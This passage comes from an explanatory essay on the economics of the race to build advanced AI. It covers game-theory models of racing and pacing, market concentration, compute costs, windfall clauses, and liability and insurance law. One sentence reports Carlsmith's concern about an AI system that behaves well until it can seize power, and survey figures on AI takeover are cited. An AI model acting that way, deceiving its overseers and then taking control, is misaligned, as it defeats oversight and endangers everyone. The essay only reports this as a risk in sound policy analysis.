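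Gan finds that the Accord will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's set-up, because developers can still choose their research shares and gain as much as before from going faster. The model is more informative about how the audits could affect safety. If the audits led every developer to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the developers would also raise capability research to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The risk would still fall from 75 to 54 percent, about as much as if one of the three developers had left the race. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent.

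Audits might instead make safety research more productive. Developers would then race faster, which would offset 26 to 34 percent of the gain, another case of risk compensation. Gan doesn't model an auditor who slows a developer directly by finding a serious problem and persuading the board to postpone a release.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, every newcomer brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies that divide a fixed pool of resources. Each company splits its share between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. As the number of companies grows, the industry as a whole shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The agreement with Gan is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on newcomers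 adding compute, although both models assume a prize for coming first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which companies race even though they expect the arrival of AGI to do them more harm than good, whereas in smaller markets they expect to benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that five equal companies are racing, the winner of a safe race gets 100, and everyone loses 100 in a disaster, which has a probability of 60 percent. Each company expects $0.4 \times 100/5 - 60$, or −52. A company that dropped out would expect −60 if the other four carried on with the same risk. Each company therefore does better by staying, although all five would prefer that nobody raced.

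Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of companies is below the critical size, they also spend more on safety, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives can fall. Above the critical size, the effect on that risk reverses. In an account of the research from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The same account describes a case for adding a competitor if it is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed and so encourages private companies to be more careful. A newcomer's aims can therefore matter more than the increase in the number of competitors.

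*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, but that companies may instead delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. The race to the bottom becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike.

### What sets the number of competitors?

Counting real competitors is harder than varying $N$ in a model. Regulators measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, ten equal companies score 1,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates an index of about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models in July 2026, the same as for about nine equal companies. Counting the frontier models that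 each developer released in 2025 instead gives about 490, the same as for about twenty.

These figures probably overstate the number of developers in the race. The usage data come from OpenRouter, one service that passes customers' requests to many models. A customer may also be happy with a cheap model that is six months behind, even though its developer has no chance of reaching the next milestone first. The three companies in the AI Futures Project's example are closer to the competitors in the race models.

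The cost of computing power keeps the number of competitors small. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 600,000. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra call computing power a major barrier to entry and expect AI companies to face growing incentives to merge with their suppliers, according to *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of their study. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a Minnesota Law Review article, disputes the view that the industry naturally tends towards a single company.

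Developers can rent this computing power, which makes entry easier than if they had to build data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. But Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Akimitsu reports that, further up the supply chain, one company makes about 86 percent of AI accelerators and another does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging they need. These suppliers, or the governments that regulate them, could strongly influence how many developers there are.

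Distrust of other developers has instead added competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence from a 2026 trial that Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the companies that Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg controlled. That agreement led to OpenAI. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI in late 2020 over concerns about safety, though To Vima reports that they also quarrelled about power and credit. Musk launched xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, according to PBS. Three of the five developers in Epoch AI's comparison therefore began at least partly in opposition to another developer.

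The same distrust gives people a reason to keep racing once they have a company. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 wrote that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Fortune (2026)). If every developer reasons this way, concern about safety adds competitors and gives each of them a motive to hurry. It also makes mergers harder, since the people involved may have chosen to leave one another's companies.

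New companies of this kind still appear, but they are much further from the frontier than their predecessors were. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 after a failed attempt to remove Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence and had raised more than $1 billion by late 2025 (Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025)). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and at that rate $1 billion would have lasted more than two years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate $1 billion would have lasted about nine days.

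## When racing is the best reply to a rival

Two competitors are enough for a race, but they may also be few enough to hold back, depending largely on how dangerous they believe the technology is. Grace illustrated this in 2022 with three games in which two players each decide whether to build something.

### From an arms race to a suicide race

The first game is an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds when the other doesn't takes everything the other has, worth 10. In the "suicide race", both players lose their 10 units if either builds. The third game mixes the two. If either player builds, both lose everything with probability $p$, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. Grace worked out the mixture for $p = 0.5$, and A's payoffs for any other value of $p$ can be calculated from her numbers.

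| | Arms race ($p = 0$) | Mixture ($p = 0.5$) | Suicide race ($p = 1$) | Any $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 9 | −1 | −11 | $9 - 20p$ |
| Only B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 | $-1 - 10p$ |

If B holds back, A does better by building when $9 - 20p$ is above zero, which means $p$ is below 0.45. If B builds, A does better by building when $-1 - 10p$ is above −10, which means $p$ is below 0.9. Below 0.45, building is better whatever B does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.45 and 0.9, it is an assurance game, in which each player does best by copying the other. Above 0.9, A does better by holding back whatever B does.

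Grace says that her parameters are made up, and nobody should read 45 percent as the point at which real companies would stop racing. The useful question is what moves the two thresholds. Let $c$ be the cost of building, $W$ the prize that a lone builder takes from the other player, and $D$ the loss in a disaster. Building alone is worthwhile when

$$p < \frac{W - c}{W + D},$$

which is the threshold from the August 2026 post with a cost of building added. Building against a rival who builds is worthwhile when

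$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{W}.$$

$D$ doesn't appear in the second condition because, if B is going to build anyway, A faces the same chance of losing $D$ whatever it does. A therefore compares only the cost of building with the prize it would otherwise lose.

| Change to Grace's numbers | Building is always better below | Building is never better above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 90% |
| A disaster is ten times as bad | 8.2% | 90% |
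| Building costs a tenth as much | 49.5% | 99% |
| The winner returns half the prize | 27% | 80% |
| A disaster is ten times as bad, and a second builder adds an equal, independent risk | 8.2% | 8.9% |

Making the disaster ten times as bad nearly eliminates the prisoner's dilemma, but it leaves a wide range in which two players who distrust each other will both build. In the last row that range almost disappears. When $p$ is 10 percent, for instance, a player whose rival builds expects −20 from also building and −19 from holding back. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a second racer adds danger of its own. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace listed this among the "game-changing factors", along with how much a slower pace improves safety and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

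### If the rival is certain to deploy

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases a much more pessimistic argument on the fact that $D$ drops out. In the model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays for the investment and, if the system is safe, takes the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer equally.

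Suppose the investment costs 1, the system is safe with probability 0.5, and each state loses 100 in a disaster. Deploying a system worth 10 has an expected payoff of $5 - 50 - 1$, or −46, while letting the rival deploy has an expected payoff of −50. Each state would therefore rather go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Going first is better than going second whenever the system is worth more than 2, but it is better than nobody deploying only when the system is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this range by raising the upper limit without changing the lower one.

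The algebra is correct, but it assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy an equally unsafe system at once. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default". Because the model assumes the competitive deployment premise, it can't be evidence for it. If the rival would also wait, the alternative to −46 is 0. If the rival deployed a year later, its system might be safer, since safety in Tan's model improves with research time.

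Tan also accepts that monitoring could change a leader's choice. A leader that could verify that its rival was years behind would have no reason to rush. But a laggard that saw the leader about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

### People can race without a reason to

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes between what people are doing and what is in their interest. Chess champions may play furiously in a room where all the prizes are for checkers. Likewise, several cities may rush to haul wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that another will get the treasure first, but their hurry doesn't show that hurrying is in their interest, since nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

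Grace thinks the confusion matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if the incentives reward speed, and the plentiful evidence that companies are moving fast doesn't establish that they do.

Even when a rival is racing by mistake, racing can be a sensible response, at least until someone corrects the mistake. In the middle range of Grace's third game, A's best reply to a rival who mistakenly builds is to build too. Grace acknowledged in 2022 that holding back doesn't necessarily make sense if you know your opponent is mistaken and racing anyway, though holding back while talking to the opponent might.

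Public statements don't show which game the companies are in. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. Players in an assurance game and in a prisoner's dilemma would both give that answer, because both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The games differ in whether a company would stay paused if it could restart secretly.

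Racing can be the wrong reply even to a rival that is certain to race. Grace made a spreadsheet in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and each player's safety work also helps the other. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival. Putting everything into safety leaves the player no chance of winning, but the player should still do it, because it gets the rival halfway to a safe system, which is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. The result depends on the rival being able and willing to use the research, since otherwise the player would give up the race for no benefit.

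### Two firms that can change speed

Each player in Grace's games decides once, but in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to what they see the other doing. Speeds run from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can strike only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. It can then happen at any moment, and it ends both firms' profits for good. In this model, pacing means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

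A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate $\beta$ as its rival's does, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. If both race, each firm's profits grow at $\alpha - \beta$. If both pace, they grow at $g(\alpha - \beta)$. Racing therefore adds $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$ to the growth of profits, and the firms have to set that against the hazard. The hazard may rise as they get further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing forever worth the same as it really is. Both firms do better by pacing if

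$$\text{effective hazard} > (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta).$$

In one of the paper's numerical examples, rescaled to months, $\alpha$ is 4 percent a month, $\beta$ is 2 percent and $g$ is one half. The threshold is then $0.5 \times 2$, or 1 percent a month.

A firm whose rival will race whatever happens makes a different comparison. Its rival's progress hurts it either way, so slowing to the pace of safety costs it the full $(1 - g)\alpha$, or 2 percent a month. The two thresholds create three regions. With firms that discount future profits at 6 percent a month and start level with each other and with safety, the values in months of current profit are:

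| Effective hazard per month | Both race | Both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 21.7 | 20 | Only racing |
| 1.8% | 17.2 | 20 | Racing or pacing |
| 2.4% | 15.6 | 20 | Only pacing |

The order is the same as in Grace's games. In the middle row, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with this hazard in which one firm is five months ahead. The leader's business is worth 17.0 months of profit if it slows down and its rival catches up and keeps racing, and 17.2 if it races from the start. Racing is therefore the best reply, though by a small margin.

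When pacing works, the leader waits at the safety line until the follower catches up, and then both advance as safety improves. Racing could resume if either breaks away, and that prospect can be enough to keep them pacing without a treaty or a regulator. But if capabilities start far ahead of safety, the leader loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, and races on even under the pacing strategy.

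Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model because it lowers both thresholds. With $g$ at 0.9 instead of 0.5, they would be 0.2 and 0.4 percent a month. This result is more hopeful than risk compensation, in which developers convert safety gains into performance. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because racing ahead of safety is then not very dangerous.

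The monthly hazard of 0.6 percent in the top row of the table would, if it continued, mean a 51 percent chance of a disaster within ten years. The firms would still rather race, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms gave any weight to the harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and the region where both always race would shrink.

### Hidden capabilities

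In the model so far, each firm can see how capable the other is. AI companies often have stronger models in their laboratories than on the market, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can then race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. By then its lead equals the lag multiplied by $1 - g$, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races in response.

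The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the danger. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 1.8 percent a month, the paper's formulas give a limit of about 30 months. At 1.2 percent, the limit is a little over 4 months. Below 1 percent, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above 2 percent it survives any lag. Outside evaluators who track a company's internal research could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. Such evaluators would help most when the danger is moderate.

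### Sharing the winner's gains

Returning half the prize lowered both of Grace's thresholds, including the one that a worse disaster did not change. Tan similarly finds that neither state would have a reason to go first if the second to finish received half the value of a safe system. If the disaster in the earlier example caused a loss of 10 instead of 100, a share of about 45 percent would be enough to remove the suicide region, and worse disasters would require shares closer to half.

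The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a gentler version. AI companies would promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the 2013 race model. In that model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which measures how much worse a rival's safe success is for the leader than its own. If the winner has to give most of the prize to good causes, winning and losing become more alike, so the pledge has the same effect as reducing enmity.

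Without a clause, a leader with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its expected payoff is also 0.2. Suppose it values a dollar given to the agreed causes at 80 cents. By the formulas of Bova and colleagues, pledging 83 percent of the prize would let it choose complete safety, because its rival would no longer gain by cutting corners to overtake. Its expected payoff would rise to 0.83, even though it gives away most of the prize, because it would be far more likely to have a prize at all.

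The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company pays while a rival stays out. For the arrangement to work, the companies must also believe that the winner will keep its word, which is hard if the winner has become powerful enough to defy the courts, and they must not dislike the chosen causes too much. In the base case of two teams, companies will pledge everything if they consider the donation at most about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. This limit rises as the race gets more dangerous, reaching 93 percent for five teams with an enmity of 1.

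Bova and colleagues also assume that nobody can earn the windfall without risking a disaster. A leader that is already completely safe can only lose by signing, and one that merely thinks it is safe would expect to lose too. Since the clause needs every signature, either leader's refusal would block it.

### Same payoffs, different estimates

Developers can want the same things and still play different games because they disagree about $p$. Using Grace's original numbers, suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 30 percent and B puts it at 60. A thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and builds. B thinks it is in an assurance game and would hold back if A did. But if B knows what A believes, it expects A to build. By B's own estimate, it then gets −7 by building and −10 by holding back, so it builds too. Evidence that raised A's estimate above 45 percent could change A's choice, but a promise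 from B to hold back wouldn't.

Real estimates differ by at least this much. Nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers whom Grace surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites survey medians of 5 to 10 percent, a forecasting group's 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and 75 percent for a takeoff at full speed. These figures describe different events, so they don't all belong in one game. But if a disaster is ten times as bad as Grace supposed, the first threshold is 8.2 percent, which falls within even the 5 to 10 percent range of survey medians.

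Developers with good intentions could still have reason to race. Rendall and colleagues note that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and they may also disagree about who is safest. Suppose, in Tan's model, that a state thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, going first seems to reduce the expected loss by 10, which would justify an investment of 1 even if the system had no commercial value. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the severity of the disaster, so the developers most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry.

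Grace, writing in Time, compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, that Bob may sprint anyway, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. If Bob also thinks he is the more careful of the two, at least one of them is wrong. This reason for racing also disappears if the rival would have waited, because then there is no worse system to prevent.

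### Is one optimist enough?

A defender of the competitive deployment premise can accept all of this and reply that one developer that sees little danger is enough to start a race. If each developer independently had a 20 percent chance of being that optimistic, the chance that at least one was would be 36 percent with two developers and 67 percent with five. Their opinions aren't fully independent, since developers read the same research and watch the same accidents, but adding developers still makes an extreme optimist more likely, which is Carlsmith's point about the winner's curse.

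In Grace's third game, an optimist restarts the race only if the others' estimates are in the middle range. Someone who put $p$ above 0.9 would hold back regardless. If the disaster is very bad and a second builder adds its own risk, anyone who put $p$ above about 0.09 would also hold back regardless.

In the two-firm model in *Racing to Ruin*, a stop is permanent and only the leader's progress creates danger. Suppose another year of progress raises a firm's profits by about 50 percent. Suppose also that both firms agree the hazard is growing exponentially, at a rate of 0.4 a year, but one thinks it is half as high as the other does. The optimist will continue for 1.7 years after the worried firm would have liked to stop. The worried firm knows this and can't reduce the danger by stopping first, so its best reply is to keep racing until the optimist stops. If the worried firm is right about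 the hazard, the extra 1.7 years carry a 64 percent chance of disaster.

Merely suspecting that a rival won't stop has a weaker effect. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that may be "crazy", meaning that they never stop whatever happens, while rational firms would like to stop if their rival did. In one of their examples, if its unit of time is a year, a firm takes two years on average to discover that its rival has stopped. Their formulas give these results:

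- If each firm thinks its rival is less than 9 percent likely to be rational, neither ever stops.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop at once or race for ever.
- Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes attractive whenever the rival seems too likely to hold out. At 50 percent, two rational firms have at most a 4.4 percent chance of racing for ever.

Firms tolerate so much suspicion here because a disaster is very likely. Stopping together is worth ten years of profit, compared with just over one for racing forever. If the hazard were smaller, firms would need more trust to stop. Faster detection makes it more likely that when one firm stops first, the other responds quickly, but it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it sees the other stop. Cutting the average delay from two years to fifteen months lowers the upper threshold from 17 to 13 percent but raises the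 lower one from 9 to 11 percent.

One developer can endanger the world even if the others don't race. If one firm in this example never stops, a disaster is certain even if its rival stopped on the first day. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, too, a high hazard can persuade one firm to slow down while its rival races, but the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. Roussel and colleagues likewise find cases in which the leading state pauses and the other races. One optimistic developer can therefore cause a catastrophe without drawing the others into a race. The catastrophe then results from a mistaken estimate of the danger, which a developer with no rivals could also make.

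Grace suggests that if AI is dangerous enough to be a bad bet for whoever builds it, spreading good information could achieve much of what an agreement would. She points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty or inspectors, because hardly anyone wants to eat it and everyone knows why. She adds that someone would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values. Information would also do little to stop a developer that understood the odds and accepted them because most of the loss would fall on others.

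## How liability and insurance change the payoffs

Liability law lets the victims of an accident claim compensation from whoever caused it. This turns an externality into a cost that the developer has to consider, so a developer that would accept a danger because the loss would fall on others has less reason to accept it.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra 10 by skipping a safety test, because the model goes on sale sooner. Skipping the test adds two percentage points to the chance of an accident that does 1,000 of harm to other people, so expected harm rises by 20. A developer that owes nothing for accidents skips the test and gains 10, but one that must compensate every victim in full runs the test, because it expects to lose 10 by skipping it.

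Much of the harm from AI would probably fall on people other than its developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers, governments and standards bodies the most responsible for dealing with the risks.

### What a victim has to prove

Under a negligence rule, victims have to show that the developer took less care than it should have. In the version named after the American judge Learned Hand, a developer should take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Skipping the test is negligent because running it costs 10 and prevents 20 of expected harm.

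Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in practice courts mostly compare a company's behaviour with the best practices of its industry. If competition has led every developer to drop a safety test, a court may find that dropping it was reasonable. The legal standard of care can then fall as developers take less care.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that strict liability should apply to developing frontier AI, much as it does to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

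The two rules can lead a careful developer to different decisions. Suppose that after the developer runs the test, the system still has a 3 percent chance of causing the accident, and that releasing it would earn 25. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing, so it releases the system even though the expected harm is 30. Under strict liability, it would have to cover that harm and would expect to lose 5, so it waits. Strict liability therefore has more influence on whether developers deploy at all.

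Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Victims must prove a defect, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In design cases, however, American courts often consider whether a safer design was reasonable, which is similar to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent. Product liability applies to an AI system only if the system counts as a product.

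Making developers liable may not increase their spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. Liability gives the supplier a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits, so they can afford to invest less. In one case, the supplier charges its customers more and nobody's safety investment changes.

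### A bill that only the racer pays

Liability can give a developer a reason to hold back even when its rival is certain to build. In Grace's games, a player in that position faced the same disaster whether or not it held back, so making the disaster worse wouldn't change its choice. Liability can, because a developer that holds back doesn't owe damages for its rival's accident.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, releasing early earned developer A 4 instead of 3 if B delayed, and 1 instead of 0 if B released. Now suppose that each developer must pay for the harm its own system does, and that the expected bill for an early release is 1.5. Releasing early is then worth 2.5 to A if B delays and −0.5 if B releases. Each developer now does better by delaying whatever the other does, so neither has to trust or monitor the other.

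This works only if a court can tell whose system caused the harm, and if the developer can pay.

### Developers that can't pay

If the developer in the first example has only 200 in assets, an accident can't cost it more than that. Skipping the test adds 4 to its expected costs and earns 10, so it skips the test. It would do the same if the harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000, because it still couldn't lose more than 200. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard analysis of this problem.

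| Developer's situation | Expected cost of skipping the test | Net gain from skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 10 |
| Full liability, and it can pay 1,000 | 20 | −10 |
| Full liability, but it can pay only 200 | 4 | 6 |
| Compulsory insurance for 1,000, and the premium depends on the test | 20 | −10 |
| Compulsory insurance for 1,000, but the insurer can't see whether it ran the test | 0 | 10 |

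Shavell compared two remedies. A regulator can require every developer to own a minimum amount, which must be more than 500 in this example, or to buy insurance. If the insurer raises the premium by the full 20 when a developer skips the test, the developer will run it. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer ran the test, insurance creates moral hazard and makes matters worse, because the developer no longer risks even its own 200. Trout reports that theory tends to favour asset requirements when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be.

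A 2001 Texas law made oil and gas drillers buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small companies' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

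If AI followed the same pattern, compulsory insurance would make developers more careful and might also reduce their number. Liability without compulsory insurance has less effect on poorer developers. For example, a start-up about to run out of money has a great deal to gain from releasing early, while a lawsuit could take little from it. The competitive deployment premise requires only one developer that liability doesn't deter.

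Evidence on manufacturers is more mixed. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in a 1993 study that liability raised American manufacturers' research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent at the average level of liability costs. Where liability costs were very high, it lowered research spending. The study measured product research in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety. Trout also cites studies in which more liability had little or no effect on product safety, partly because customers already punish unsafe products.

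### Are AI companies judgment-proof?

Trout argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the main problem in frontier AI was that companies were judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages they might owe. He expected to find the same in 2025 but concluded that this wasn't the main problem. He considered whether each company could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily. Many start-ups would probably go bankrupt, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

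Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but by June 2026 it was worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A $20 billion bill would be a third of the company's value at the first figure and about 2 percent at the second. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence matter more.

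But insurers can pay at most $20 billion, and an AI disaster could do much more harm than that. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts about AI catastrophes, such as those causing more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing one within five years. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. A company's market value is a poor guide to what victims would receive, since it would probably collapse after such an accident. Even the richest developers are therefore judgment-proof for the disasters described in the catastrophe arguments.

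### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to bring or hear a lawsuit. Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller accident reveals that danger, courts should use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, to charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked.

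Suppose a system has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that does 50 of harm, and a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that does 100,000. The expected harm is 2.5 from the accident and 100 from the catastrophe. To make the developer count the 100, a court would add punitive damages of

$$\frac{0.001 \times 100{,}000}{0.05} = 2{,}000$$

whenever the smaller accident happened. The developer's expected bill would then be 5 percent of 2,050, or 102.5, which equals the total expected harm.

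A developer that owns only 200 can't pay 2,050 either, so the proposal also needs insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a summary of a talk by Weil, lists strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities as parts of one scheme.

The formula depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If that probability is 0.01 percent, the right award is 200, and if it is 1 percent, the right award is 20,000. Experts whose risk estimates differ by a factor of a hundred would disagree by the same factor about the damages.

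American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, says that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The award in the example is 40 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

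Developers might also prevent the small accidents without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a filter halves the chance of the accident but leaves the catastrophe just as likely. If courts keep awarding 2,000, the developer's expected bill falls by half, although the world is hardly any safer. A court could double the award to 4,000 to make up for this, but it would have to know that the filter had not reduced the larger risk. Weil acknowledges the problem in the comments on the *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* post, and says courts should give heavy weight to how much preventing a particular kind of accident also reduces the catastrophic risk.

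Some catastrophes may come without an earlier accident that could lead to a lawsuit. Carlsmith, for example, worries about a system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power.

### Proof and delay

If victims in ordinary lawsuits can prove what caused their injuries less than half the time, the developer's expected liability for skipping the test falls from 20 to below 10, so it skips the test. Causation may be especially hard to prove when several AI systems were involved in an accident, or when a criminal used an AI system.

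Delay has a similar effect. If a developer discounts future costs at 10 percent a year and courts add no interest, a bill of 20 that arrives in eight years counts as only 9.3 today. In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash that had involved its Autopilot software more than six years earlier. The whole takeoff lasts only 18 months in the main case of Gan's race model. A developer that expects AI to transform the world before a trial begins may give the damages very little weight.

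Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem. Liability does deal directly with the externality, but a court usually has to wait for an injury, while a regulator can stop a release before anyone is hurt.

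### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims don't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, such as injury, property damage and lost data. In most cases, a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI systems that their developers don't fully understand.

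The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore still depend mostly on each country's own law.

In the United States, liability law comes mainly from the states. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would hold developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their models. California passed a narrower law in 2025, AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. California's law on frontier developers (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, rely on penalties that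 the state collects and give accident victims no new right to sue.

Courts have begun to decide how older rules apply to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and treated the company's chatbot app as a product for that purpose. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) describes three other important cases:

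- The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after discussing his mental health with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They say the company designed the product to encourage psychological dependency.
- The Florida jury in the Tesla case awarded more than $240 million. About $200 million of it was punitive damages.
- Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, the largest copyright settlement in history.

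These cases show that AI companies can face large bills, but they are only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk. Each involved identifiable victims and a functioning court. The largest payment was for copying books, which is unrelated to releasing a model too early.

### What insurers can do, and what they need

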